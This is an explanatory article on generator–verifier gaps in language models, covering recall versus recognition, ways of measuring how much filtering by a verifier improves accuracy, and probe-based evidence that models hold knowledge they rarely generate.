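# Generator–verifier gaps in language models, and whether recognizing a correct answer counts as knowing it

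## What it means to check an answer one cannot produce

A generator–verifier gap, also called a "generation–verification gap", is the extent to which checking or selecting answers succeeds where producing them fails. The generator produces an answer to a question and is usually a language model in this literature. The verifier judges a proposed answer, and can be a second model, a computer program, a person, or the same model used differently.

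People can recognize names they cannot recall. A guest at a school reunion may be unable to recall the name of the man who sat behind her in chemistry, yet pick it at once from the list at the door. Bahrick, Bahrick and Wittlinger (1975), in *Fifty years of memory for names and faces*, tested 392 high school graduates on names and portraits from their own yearbooks, between two weeks and 57 years after graduation. The graduates identified and matched names and faces with about 90% accuracy for at least 15 years, while their unaided recall of names fell by 60% over 48 years. Seeing a classmate's portrait helped them less than seeing the printed name. When they had to name classmates from portraits, their performance also declined steadily, according to Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991) in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*.

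Psychologists distinguish recall, which is producing a name, from recognition, which is picking it out. On one long-standing account, recall requires searching memory and then deciding whether the result is right, while recognition requires only the decision. This account is incomplete, because Endel Tulving and his colleagues found that under some conditions people recalled words they had just failed to recognize. But it is still useful for thinking about language models, where engineers build the search and the decision as separate steps.

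Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model, for the final scores of professional basketball games. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score half the time. When shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If the two verdicts are independent, multiplying these rates implies that the model, shown one right and one wrong score for the same game, would accept only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise, it would accept both or neither. The 50% and 80% figures aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right but almost no basketball scores.

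### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network: a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which developers tune during training until the function predicts text well. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To extend a text, a computer runs the tokens through the network's layers once (a forward pass), and the last layer gives a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

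$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one such step with a toy vocabulary of three tokens. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The computer samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next forward pass. At $\tau = 0.5$, the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86 (the paper prints 0.90), and at $\tau = 2$ it falls to about 0.50. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most likely token. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes greedy decoding as the simplest method and temperature sampling as the one most models use.

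A model has a distribution of answers to a question. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model that gives each of ten correct tokens a probability of 0.8 will write the full string only about one time in ten. If the correct answer has a probability of one in a thousand, a user who asks once will almost certainly not see it, but someone who draws a thousand samples has about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. Whether a model can produce an answer therefore depends on how many tries it gets.

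Whether a model can produce an answer also depends on how much it writes first. A chain of thought is the working a model writes out before its final answer. Each token of the working becomes input to the next forward pass, so later steps can build on earlier ones. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when they trained it to give the final answer directly.

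The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer line by line. A model with a chain of thought proposed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and chose coffee. Its written reasons for rejecting the other two are muddled (it remarks that they "seem to fit well" while setting them aside), but the choice is right. The second model both generates and verifies within a single stretch of text, so "generator" and "verifier" are better read as names for uses of a model than for kinds of model.

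Running a trained model is called inference, and the inference budget is the computation allowed for answering, measured in tokens, samples or time. Longer chains of thought and additional samples both use more of this budget. According to the same report, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more training data, while recent progress has come increasingly from extra computation at inference and from training after the initial stage.

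### How a language model can judge an answer

The simplest way to get a model's judgment of an answer is to ask a yes/no question. Davidson and colleagues gave the smaller, openly available models they tested a problem and a proposed answer, and asked them to reason and then write "True" or "False". They asked each question in two forms, once asking whether the answer is correct and once whether it is incorrect. Otherwise, a model that tends to agree would look like a good judge of correct answers.

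A verifier can also return a score. Cobbe and colleagues trained a language model to output, after every token of a proposed solution, the probability that the solution is correct, and then ranked many solutions by that probability. A model can instead choose among candidate answers. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) measures recognition this way, with multiple-choice questions.

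A model choosing among candidate answers only has to rate the correct one above the others. A yes/no verdict requires a cut-off, so the model must also be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The difficulty also depends on the wrong candidates. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can rule out "Banana" as France's capital far more easily than "London", and it could reject 12–9 as a professional basketball score without having stored anything about that particular game.

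Ulric Neisser raised an older version of this worry about people. Objecting to a later Bahrick study on school Spanish, he argued that people may keep only a general outline of a subject and use it to reconstruct the particulars. Conway and colleagues explained that such an outline could help people guess better than chance on a recognition test, which would look like memory of specific facts. They gave their own tests on a university psychology course to a control group who had never taken it, and that group never reliably beat chance. This is a good way to check whether general knowledge is enough to pass a test, but it is harder to do with a language model because a comparable model trained on everything except the facts in question is not easy to find.

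If the prompt allows reasoning before the verdict, the model can work out its own answer to the open question and then compare it with the candidate, a possibility with no real counterpart in the yearbook tests. A correct verdict then doesn't by itself show that the model recognized an answer it couldn't recall.

### Three kinds of gap

Davidson and colleagues complain, reasonably, that researchers speak of "the" gap across very different tasks. They distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps.

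A factual gap is the difference between recall and recognition. A model might fail on "What is the capital of France?" and still answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" correctly. Neither question requires calculation, and a model that has never met the fact can only infer it from other facts or guess it by luck. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap comes partly from the size of the output. Verifying an answer means choosing between a couple of tokens, while answering an open question means generating a sequence from the full vocabulary, which can go wrong at each step. How often the training text contained the fact also seems to matter, since in their training experiments models learned to verify new facts before they could generate them. Such a gap can in principle be traced to particular sentences in the training data.

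Computational gaps come from the problem. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while without a calculator, but anyone can check 83 and 97 with one multiplication. The person knows every fact needed and lacks only the time to search, so a larger inference budget should help directly. Davidson and colleagues tie this kind of gap to the distinction in computer science between P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, those whose solutions it can check quickly. They write that for many problems finding a solution is "provably harder" than checking one. That is too strong as a description of P and NP, because most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

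Their example of an aesthetic gap is a reader who recognizes the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose but couldn't write a page of it. Language models have likewise preferred stronger models' outputs to their own without being able to match them. Aesthetic gaps are hard to measure because there is no answer key. We can count how often a model accepts a true basketball score, but we can compare its preference for one essay over another only with someone else's preference. The model's preference might also depend more on length or polish than on quality. The relevant training data is presumably more scattered, too, than it is for facts or reasoning.

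If the causes differ, the remedies should too, and a result about one kind of gap is weak evidence about the others. More search should narrow a computational gap, but its effect is much less clear when the model recognizes a fact it cannot recall. The labels also don't resolve hard cases. School mathematics looks computational, but someone who sees only the answer "11 sodas left" has to solve the problem to check it.

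### From trained verifiers to self-checking

Generate-and-check search, which samples many candidate answers and keeps what a verifier accepts, took its modern form in school mathematics. Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, hired contractors to write a set of 8,500 word problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The researchers briefly trained a generator on them, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. For each new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that had to answer in one try.

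Cobbe and colleagues justified the design partly by claiming that verifying is generally simpler than generating, but their results suggest a more modest conclusion. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They infer that the verifier may often rely on coarse cues and do little thorough checking. Performance rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell, which they attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Because solutions were labeled by their final answers alone, some with faulty reasoning were marked correct in the training data.

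Researchers then began using verification to train models. *V-STaR* (2024) added trained verifiers to self-training, in which a model learns from its own solutions. A more ambitious approach is self-verification, in which the same model produces and judges answers, so it could in principle improve without an outside grader. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the generator–verifier gap as the theoretical foundation for models refining their own answers, but warns that the gap is not universal. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to check solutions also improved the solutions it generated, but training it to generate better solutions did not improve its checking. Small models may lack the judgment that self-verification requires. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model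 Reasoning* (2026), they frequently changed correct first solutions into wrong ones when revising.

### Recognition, search and knowledge

One philosophical question the gap raises is whether recognition is knowledge. A reunion guest who can't recall a man's name but would recognize it seems to know it in one sense and not in another. Confidence is a poor guide here. Conway and colleagues found that, many years after their course, former students remembered the material accurately without being aware that they did. If a model accepts the right basketball score but can't supply it, it may know the score, or it may only be able to tell likely scores from unlikely ones.

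The other question is whether a model knows an answer that only a search finds. Suppose a generator writes one correct solution among 99 wrong ones and a verifier picks it out. The generator wrote the solution, but nothing in its output marked it as better than the rest, and the verifier wrote none of them. At the extreme, a program that prints random characters will eventually print any answer, but nobody would say it knows the answer. A model that succeeds on half its tries is very different from that program, and it isn't obvious where between the two a generator starts to count as knowing the answer.

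Both questions bear on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check. An ELK method needs an account of what the model knows. Without one, nobody can tell whether a model that recognizes an answer but never gives it unprompted is withholding knowledge or has none to report.

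## How the gap is measured

One way to measure the gap is to let a verifier throw out some of a model's answers and see how much more accurate the remaining ones are. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this measure formally. A simpler alternative is to compare a model's score on a yes/no test with its score on open questions, but this can easily show a large gap even for a model that recognizes nothing it can't produce.

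### Accuracy gained by filtering

Song and colleagues start with a generator $f$, which gives each possible answer $y$ to a question $x$ a probability $f(y\mid x)$. An answer is worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $J(f)$ is the average worth of one sampled answer over all questions, which is just the model's accuracy in one try. A verifier $g$, which may be the same model, has no answer key, so it gives each answer a proxy score $\hat u_g(x,y)$. A weight function $w$ turns the scores into weights. Multiplying the original probabilities by the weights, and rescaling so that they sum to 1, gives the reweighted distribution:

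$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y\mid x)=\frac{f(y\mid x)\,w(\hat u_g(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}f(y'\mid x)\,w(\hat u_g(x,y'))}$$

The gap is the accuracy of this new distribution minus the accuracy of the old one:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f[w(\hat u_g)])-J(f)$$

Suppose a model is given a sum whose correct answer is 12. It answers 12 30% of the time, 14 50% of the time and 10 20% of the time, and the verifier scores these answers 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9. Keeping only answers that score at least 0.8 leaves 12 and 10, which raises the probability of 12 to 0.3/0.5, or 60%, a gap of 30 points. Reinforcement learning corresponds to a softer weighting, $w(s)=e^{s/\beta}$, which discards nothing. With $\beta=0.5$, it raises the probability of 12 to only 44%, a gap of 14 points. The size of the gap therefore depends on how we use the scores as well as on how good they are.

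A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, however good its verifier. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement on that question and then averages over questions:

$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{rel}}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\text{accuracy on }x\text{ after filtering}-\text{accuracy on }x\text{ before}}{1-\text{accuracy on }x\text{ before}}\right]$$

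### Where the scores come from

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and collected verdicts in three ways. In the simplest, the model reads a problem and a solution and replies "Correct" or "Incorrect", writing no reasoning. The score is the probability of "Correct" divided by the combined probability of the two words. In the second, the model justifies its judgment in up to 50 words and then gives either a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10. Ten was the most common mark for every model they plotted. The third is a knockout tournament in which the model compares answers in pairs and the preferred one advances, so five rounds reduce 32 answers to one.

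These methods can give different answers about whether a model has a gap. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-1.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems by Cobbe and colleagues. Keeping the answers with the highest probability of "Correct" lowered the model's accuracy by 5.6 points, while filtering by reasoned verdicts raised it by 1.8 and the tournament raised it by 3.2. The methods also seem to detect different mistakes. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2, the one-word verdict gave a gap of 5.3 points and the marks gave 2.8, but keeping only answers that passed both filters gave 7.7. None of these numbers alone measures how much a model can recognize. Some of the gain may reflect formatting rather than mathematics, since the prompts for reasoned verdicts told the model to fail any solution that lacked a set phrase introducing the final answer.

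The relative gap also needs some care. Small losses on easy questions affect it heavily, so it can be negative even when the plain gap is positive. When Qwen-1.5 7B scored its own answers and the researchers kept those with a 9 or more, the plain gap was +0.70 points but the relative gap was −0.35%. If accuracy on one question falls from 99% to 95%, the plain gap is −4 points and the relative gap is −400%. For the one-word verdicts of the Qwen models, however, the published relative gaps match, to within rounding, a simpler calculation that divides the overall gap by the overall room for improvement. Song and colleagues may have computed these differently from the others, in which case relative gaps for different methods are not quite comparable.

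The one-word verdict closely resembles an earlier score called P(True). Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models at Anthropic answer a question, then showed them the question again with the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). Without worked examples in the prompt, it was typically near 50% and not very informative. With examples it became reasonably well calibrated, and on short-answer tasks it improved further when the prompt also listed five of the model's own sampled answers for comparison.

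Kadavath and colleagues then found that answers with P(True) above 0.5 were substantially more accurate than answers overall, and that the difference grew with model size. This measure resembles the gap of Song and colleagues with a cut-off of 0.5, except that it pools answers to all questions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 10% of the time on the hard half. A verifier that can only distinguish easy questions from hard ones could accept every answer to the easy questions and none to the hard ones. Pooled accuracy would rise from 50% to 90%, even though the verifier never distinguished a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. Keeping a fixed share of the answers to each question, as Song and colleagues did in some of their tests, prevents such a gain.

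### Majority voting as a verifier

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use a definition based on selection. The model generates $n$ answers, and a verifier picks one of them. If the picked answer is right more often than a single sampled answer, there is a positive gap:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ver}}(n)>\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{gen}}$$

Measuring the gap this way doesn't require the verifier to examine the answers' content. Shafayat and colleagues use majority voting, which groups the samples by final answer and picks the most common one. They describe a positive gap as greater proficiency in "recognizing correct solutions within a set of candidates", but majority voting only counts how many samples give each answer.

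If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over twenty wrong answers, a vote over 32 samples will almost always pick the right answer, which gives a gap of nearly 60 points. If one wrong answer had a probability of 45% instead, a large enough vote would almost always pick that one, and the gap would be about −40 points. The model doesn't judge any answers in either case. The result depends on whether the right answer is the one the model generates most often. For answers one token long, greedy decoding would return the same answer as a large vote, so there would be no gap between the two.

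A gap measured by majority voting is better described as a fact about the generator's distribution of answers than as recognition. Voting also can't reveal the cases that matter most here, in which the right answer is rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem from two sets of mathematics problems and found that correct solutions were rare for many of them. A vote misses such answers unless the wrong ones are even more scattered, but a strong verifier that reads the solutions can find them, as *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out.

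### How accurate accepted answers are

Two rates describe a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. Let $t$ be the share of right answers it accepts (the true-positive rate) and $e$ the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false-positive rate). Assume for now that every problem is equally hard, so the generator has the same probability $p$ of getting each one right in one try.

With $p=0.30$, a thousand samples contain 300 right answers and 700 wrong ones. A verifier with $t=0.8$ and $e=0.2$ accepts 240 of the right answers and 140 of the wrong ones. Of the 380 accepted answers, 240 are right, which is 63%. In general, the accuracy of accepted answers is

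$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)e}$$

The gap in this example is 33 points, and the relative gap is 33/70, or 0.47. If the generator is right only 2% of the time, a thousand samples contain 20 right answers and 980 wrong ones. The same verifier accepts 16 of the right answers and 196 of the wrong ones, so only 7.5% of the answers it accepts are right. To get back to 63%, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 20% to just under 1%.

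The formula is easier to read as odds. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right, $p/(1-p)$, by $t/e$, which is 4 for this verifier. The gap is positive exactly when $t$ exceeds $e$, and its size depends heavily on $p$:

| Accuracy in one try ($p$) | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | 5.5 points | 0.06 |
| 30% | 63% | 33 points | 0.47 |
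| 90% | 97% | 7 points | 0.73 |

The verifier distinguishes correct from incorrect answers equally well in all three rows, but the plain gap is largest in the middle row, while the relative gap keeps rising with $p$. This complicates one of the main results in *Mind the Gap*. Song and colleagues found that when models scored answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining, while the plain gap showed no clear trend. But models trained with more computation also tend to answer more questions correctly, which alone would raise the relative gap. The trend is therefore fairly weak evidence that these models are better judges. It is still some evidence, because a better generator's mistakes are probably harder to catch. Song and colleagues give this as the reason they measured smaller gaps for stronger generators when they held the verifier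 fixed.

### What more samples can and cannot do

Suppose we keep sampling until the verifier accepts something. Each sample is right and accepted with probability $pt$, and accepted at all with probability $s=pt+(1-p)e$. For the first accepted answer to come at try $i$ and be right, the verifier must reject $i-1$ answers and then accept a right one. Adding up these probabilities over all possible tries gives

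$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-s)^{i-1}\,pt=\frac{pt}{s}$$

which is the formula for accepted answers again. Rejected samples change nothing about the next one, so a long wait doesn't make the answer that ends it any more trustworthy. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, conclude that an imperfect verifier caps the accuracy of this kind of search whatever the inference budget.

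With a limited number of samples, the search may end with nothing accepted. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, counts that as a failure and shows that the chance of submitting a right answer after up to $N$ samples is

$$\frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

For the verifier above and $p=0.30$, this is 24% with one sample, 57% with five, and never more than 63% with any number of samples. Extra samples help only because they make the verifier more likely to accept at least one answer.

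When problems differ in difficulty, the accuracy of accepted answers can fall as the search goes on. In a test where half the problems have $p=0.30$ and half have $p=0.02$, 43% of the accepted answers are right after one sample per problem, because most accepted answers belong to the easier problems. If the search continues until every problem has an accepted answer, that figure drops to 35%. The share of all problems with an accepted answer that is right still rises, from 13% to 35%, so whether the longer search is worthwhile depends on how much harm the wrong answers do. In programming tests, Stroebl and colleagues found that once wrong programs carried a realistic penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics, where accepted answers were more often wrong on problems that needed more samples before the verifier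 accepted any.

In this literature, "false-positive rate" can mean either $e$, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, or the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues used a benchmark's ordinary unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) as the verifier and a more extensive hidden set to decide which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar reports that $e$ rises as generators get stronger. Both findings can be true because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are more likely to pass. Since $e$ depends on the generator as well as the verifier, a rate measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's.

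Coverage, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, has no such ceiling:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At $p=0.02$, coverage is 18% with 10 samples and 87% with 100. Generate-and-check search would reach these rates with a perfect verifier but stay at 7.5% with the verifier above. High coverage therefore shows that a model's samples include right answers, but it doesn't measure whether anyone could pick them out.

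Assuming that all problems are equally hard greatly overstates coverage. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, solves problems from a standard mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that rate, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The rates measured for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With many more samples, coverage reaches 98%, but the accuracy of majority voting stays near 43%.

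Picking the highest-scoring answer can give a different accuracy from accepting the first one above a cut-off. Iyengar shows that when the highest-scoring answer is picked, accuracy approaches the share of right answers at the very top of the score range as the number of samples grows. This share can be higher or lower than the share among all answers above the cut-off. When it is low, extra samples can eventually reduce accuracy, as Cobbe and colleagues found.

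### Chance levels and the choice of wrong answers

Many studies measure the gap by giving a model two tests, one of open questions and one of yes/no questions, and subtracting one accuracy from the other. Suppose a model can both produce and judge 40% of the facts on a test and knows nothing about the rest. It scores about 40% on the open questions. On a yes/no test with equal numbers of right and wrong candidates, it gets that 40% right and guesses correctly on about half of the remaining 60%, for a total of about 70%. The 30-point difference comes entirely from guessing, so it isn't evidence that the model recognizes answers it can't produce.

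Open questions usually have a chance level near zero, but there are exceptions. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer from 1 to 100. A model that picked integers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time. Repeated sampling raises the chance level further, and two random guesses would give a coverage of about 93%.

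The mix of right and wrong candidates also affects the score. If 90% of the candidates are right, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate. Davidson and colleagues correct for this. Writing $\alpha$ for the share of candidates that are wrong, they define the verifier's utility as its accuracy on that mix and subtract what it could get by always giving the more common verdict:

$$U_V=(1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha(1-e),\qquad U'_V=U_V-\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)$$

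At $\alpha=0.1$ a verifier must beat 90% to get a positive score, and at $\alpha=0.5$ it must beat 50%.

This correction helps, but $U'_V$ still isn't on the same scale as accuracy on open questions. With equal numbers of right and wrong candidates, it can't exceed 0.5. The model that knows 40% of the facts would get 0.20, so its verification would look worse than its generation. Dividing by the largest possible value fixes this and gives 0.40. For the older basketball games in the first section, GPT 5.4's verdicts on right and wrong final scores average 84% accuracy, so its corrected utility is 0.34, or 0.68 after dividing by 0.5. It could produce half the final scores itself, which leaves a gap of about 18 points instead of the original 34. This figure assumes that a model either knows a fact or guesses blindly, but it may have partial information about which final scores are plausible.

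Self-verification has the opposite problem when a model is usually wrong. A useless verifier that rejects everything would be 98% accurate on answers from a generator with $p=0.02$. Davidson and colleagues also define a self-improvement version of the gap, which subtracts generation accuracy from verdict accuracy on the model's own mix of right and wrong answers. For a single sample, this verifier would get a gap of 96 points. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem with the Brier score, the average squared difference between P(True) and the truth, where lower is better. Small models got good Brier scores on programming tasks because nearly all their programs were wrong and easy to recognize as wrong.

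Song and colleagues' filtering gap avoids these problems. A verifier that accepts every answer, or accepts answers at random, leaves accuracy unchanged and gets a gap of zero. If it rejects every answer, there are none left to measure accuracy on.

Wrong answers that are too easy to reject can produce a large gap on their own by raising the verifier's measured accuracy, and correcting for chance does not fix this. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and half of plausible wrong ones, but rejects every absurd one. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its verdicts are 90% accurate if the wrong answers are all absurd and 65% accurate if they are all plausible.

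The test is stricter when the wrong candidates are the model's own mistakes, since it already finds those answers plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size had less trouble judging samples from smaller models, and they suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers. But if a model never produces the right answer, the experimenter has to add it from another source. The experimenter can then count how often the right answer scores higher than a wrong one in a pairwise comparison, where chance is 50% regardless of the mix of right and wrong candidates.

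## Answers a model ranks first but never produces

If a model never produces the right answer to a question, we can still add that answer to the ones it does produce and see where it ranks. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this with three open models in *Inside-Out*. For 9% of questions, a score computed from the model's internal states ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 tries.

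### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method $S$, which gives each candidate answer a number. They take the plausible answers to a question $q$ and form every pair of one correct answer $a$ and one incorrect answer $\tilde a$, counting different phrasings of the correct answer separately. The model's knowledge is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

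$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, and the bracket equals 1 for a pair ranked correctly and 0 otherwise. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question. Knowledge is perfect when the share is 1.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia generates "Canberra" with probability 0.30, "the city of Canberra" with 0.02, "Sydney" with 0.60, "Melbourne" with 0.05 and "Perth" with 0.01. Pairing each of the two correct phrasings with each of the three wrong answers gives six pairs. "Canberra" is more probable than "Melbourne" and "Perth", and "the city of Canberra" is more probable than only "Perth", so the correct phrasing ranks higher in three of the six pairs and the model's knowledge score is 0.5. If another scoring method ranks both correct phrasings above all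 three wrong answers, the same model gets a perfect score of 1 by that method.

Because every comparison is between answers to the same question, a score that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones gains nothing.

Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, and internal if it can use the intermediate results of the model's computation. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if its measured knowledge of them is higher, on average, under some internal score than under every external score, by more than chance would explain. No experiment can try every external score, so evidence of hidden knowledge is always relative to those tested.

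### A thousand answers to each question

The three models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each answered about 1,700 questions without access to any documents. The questions asked who a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade.

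The researchers collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples per question, and had a larger model from a different family grade them. Human checks suggested that 91% to 100% of the answers the grader marked correct really were correct, depending on the relation. For 64% of questions, the dataset's own wording of the answer never appeared among the samples, so the researchers added it.

They compared three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct.

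The internal score came from a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that its layers compute. This probe was linear, meaning that it multiplied each number in one hidden state by a weight, added the results and converted the total into a probability that the answer was correct. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 separate questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They used only questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. Otherwise, most right answers would come from questions the model could answer and most wrong ones from questions it couldn't, so the probe might learn to detect familiar questions instead of correct answers.

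### What the probe added

For every model and every relation, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than any external score. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the best external score had ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would have ranked 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The best external score was always P(True), the model's own verdict on an answer, which ranked pairs better than the model's probability of generating the answer. This part of the generator–verifier gap can be seen without access to the model's internals.

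In 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked first a true answer that the model had not sampled. That share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model sampled no correct answer in any wording and gave the true one a probability below 1%. Both shares are far higher than luck would produce. The spouse questions alone had about 315,000 graded answers across the three models, or more than 200 per question, and a random ranking would put one right answer above 200 wrong ones about 0.5% of the time. An answer missing from 1,000 samples is not necessarily one the model never produces, since an answer with a probability of 0.3% has a 5% chance of not appearing.

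Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose one answer per question. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| Method of choosing | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common sample | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the true answer added if missing | 32.0% |
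| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

Choosing answers by the probe beat greedy decoding by a relative 12%, or 2.5 percentage points. Adding the missing true answers would raise the relative gain to about 52%. Gekhman and colleagues describe the extra 40% as inaccessible, since the models practically never sample those answers. They don't report results for choosing by P(True), so it is unclear how much of the 12% depends on access to hidden states.

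The opposite failure was more common. On about 21% of questions, the model produced a correct answer but the probe ranked a wrong one first. On about 8%, the model never produced the true answer, but the probe would have ranked it first if the model had. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the answers in the larger group were guesses.

Gemma had more hidden knowledge than Llama but benefited less from choosing answers by the probe, which improved on greedy decoding by 4.4% for Gemma and 14.9% for Llama. The two orders can differ because choosing an answer depends only on which one the probe ranks first, while the knowledge measure counts every pair. Gemma's large gap between probe and external scores may also reflect poor external scores more than an especially good probe.

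### The Volvo B58

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus chassis made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
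| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked it first. Gemma counts as knowing this fact perfectly because the definition requires only that right answers score higher than wrong ones. The other correct answer, "Volvo", scored barely higher than the incorrect "BMW Group". The probe's highest score was only 0.465, so a yes/no cut-off of 0.5 would reject all six answers, including both correct ones.

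The example also shows that a perfect ranking can have a shallow cause. A rule that preferred any answer sharing a word with the question would rank all eight pairs correctly without any information about buses. Most of the questions don't offer such an obvious clue.

### Whether the model or the probe knows

Gekhman and colleagues compare their finding to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. A person in that state usually accepts the word as soon as someone says it. In their study, however, a classifier they trained picks out the answer, and the model may still endorse a wrong one when asked directly, so it is reasonable to ask whether the knowledge is in the classifier rather than the model.

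The simplest version of this worry is that the probe memorized its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this, using probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which the same kind of probe could learn only by memorizing. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one more layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have got most of its accuracy on the real task by memorizing.

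A high score on such a control can be misleading about where the information comes from. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that reached 74% on one, even though other tests indicated that the method itself did little of the learning.

Gekhman and colleagues don't report a control task, but testing on held-out facts serves much the same purpose. They removed test questions from the training set, so the probe can't have memorized who makes the Volvo B58. Memorizing a random label for one fact wouldn't help the probe with another. Hewitt and Liang's control task can be learned only because the same words recur in the training and test data.

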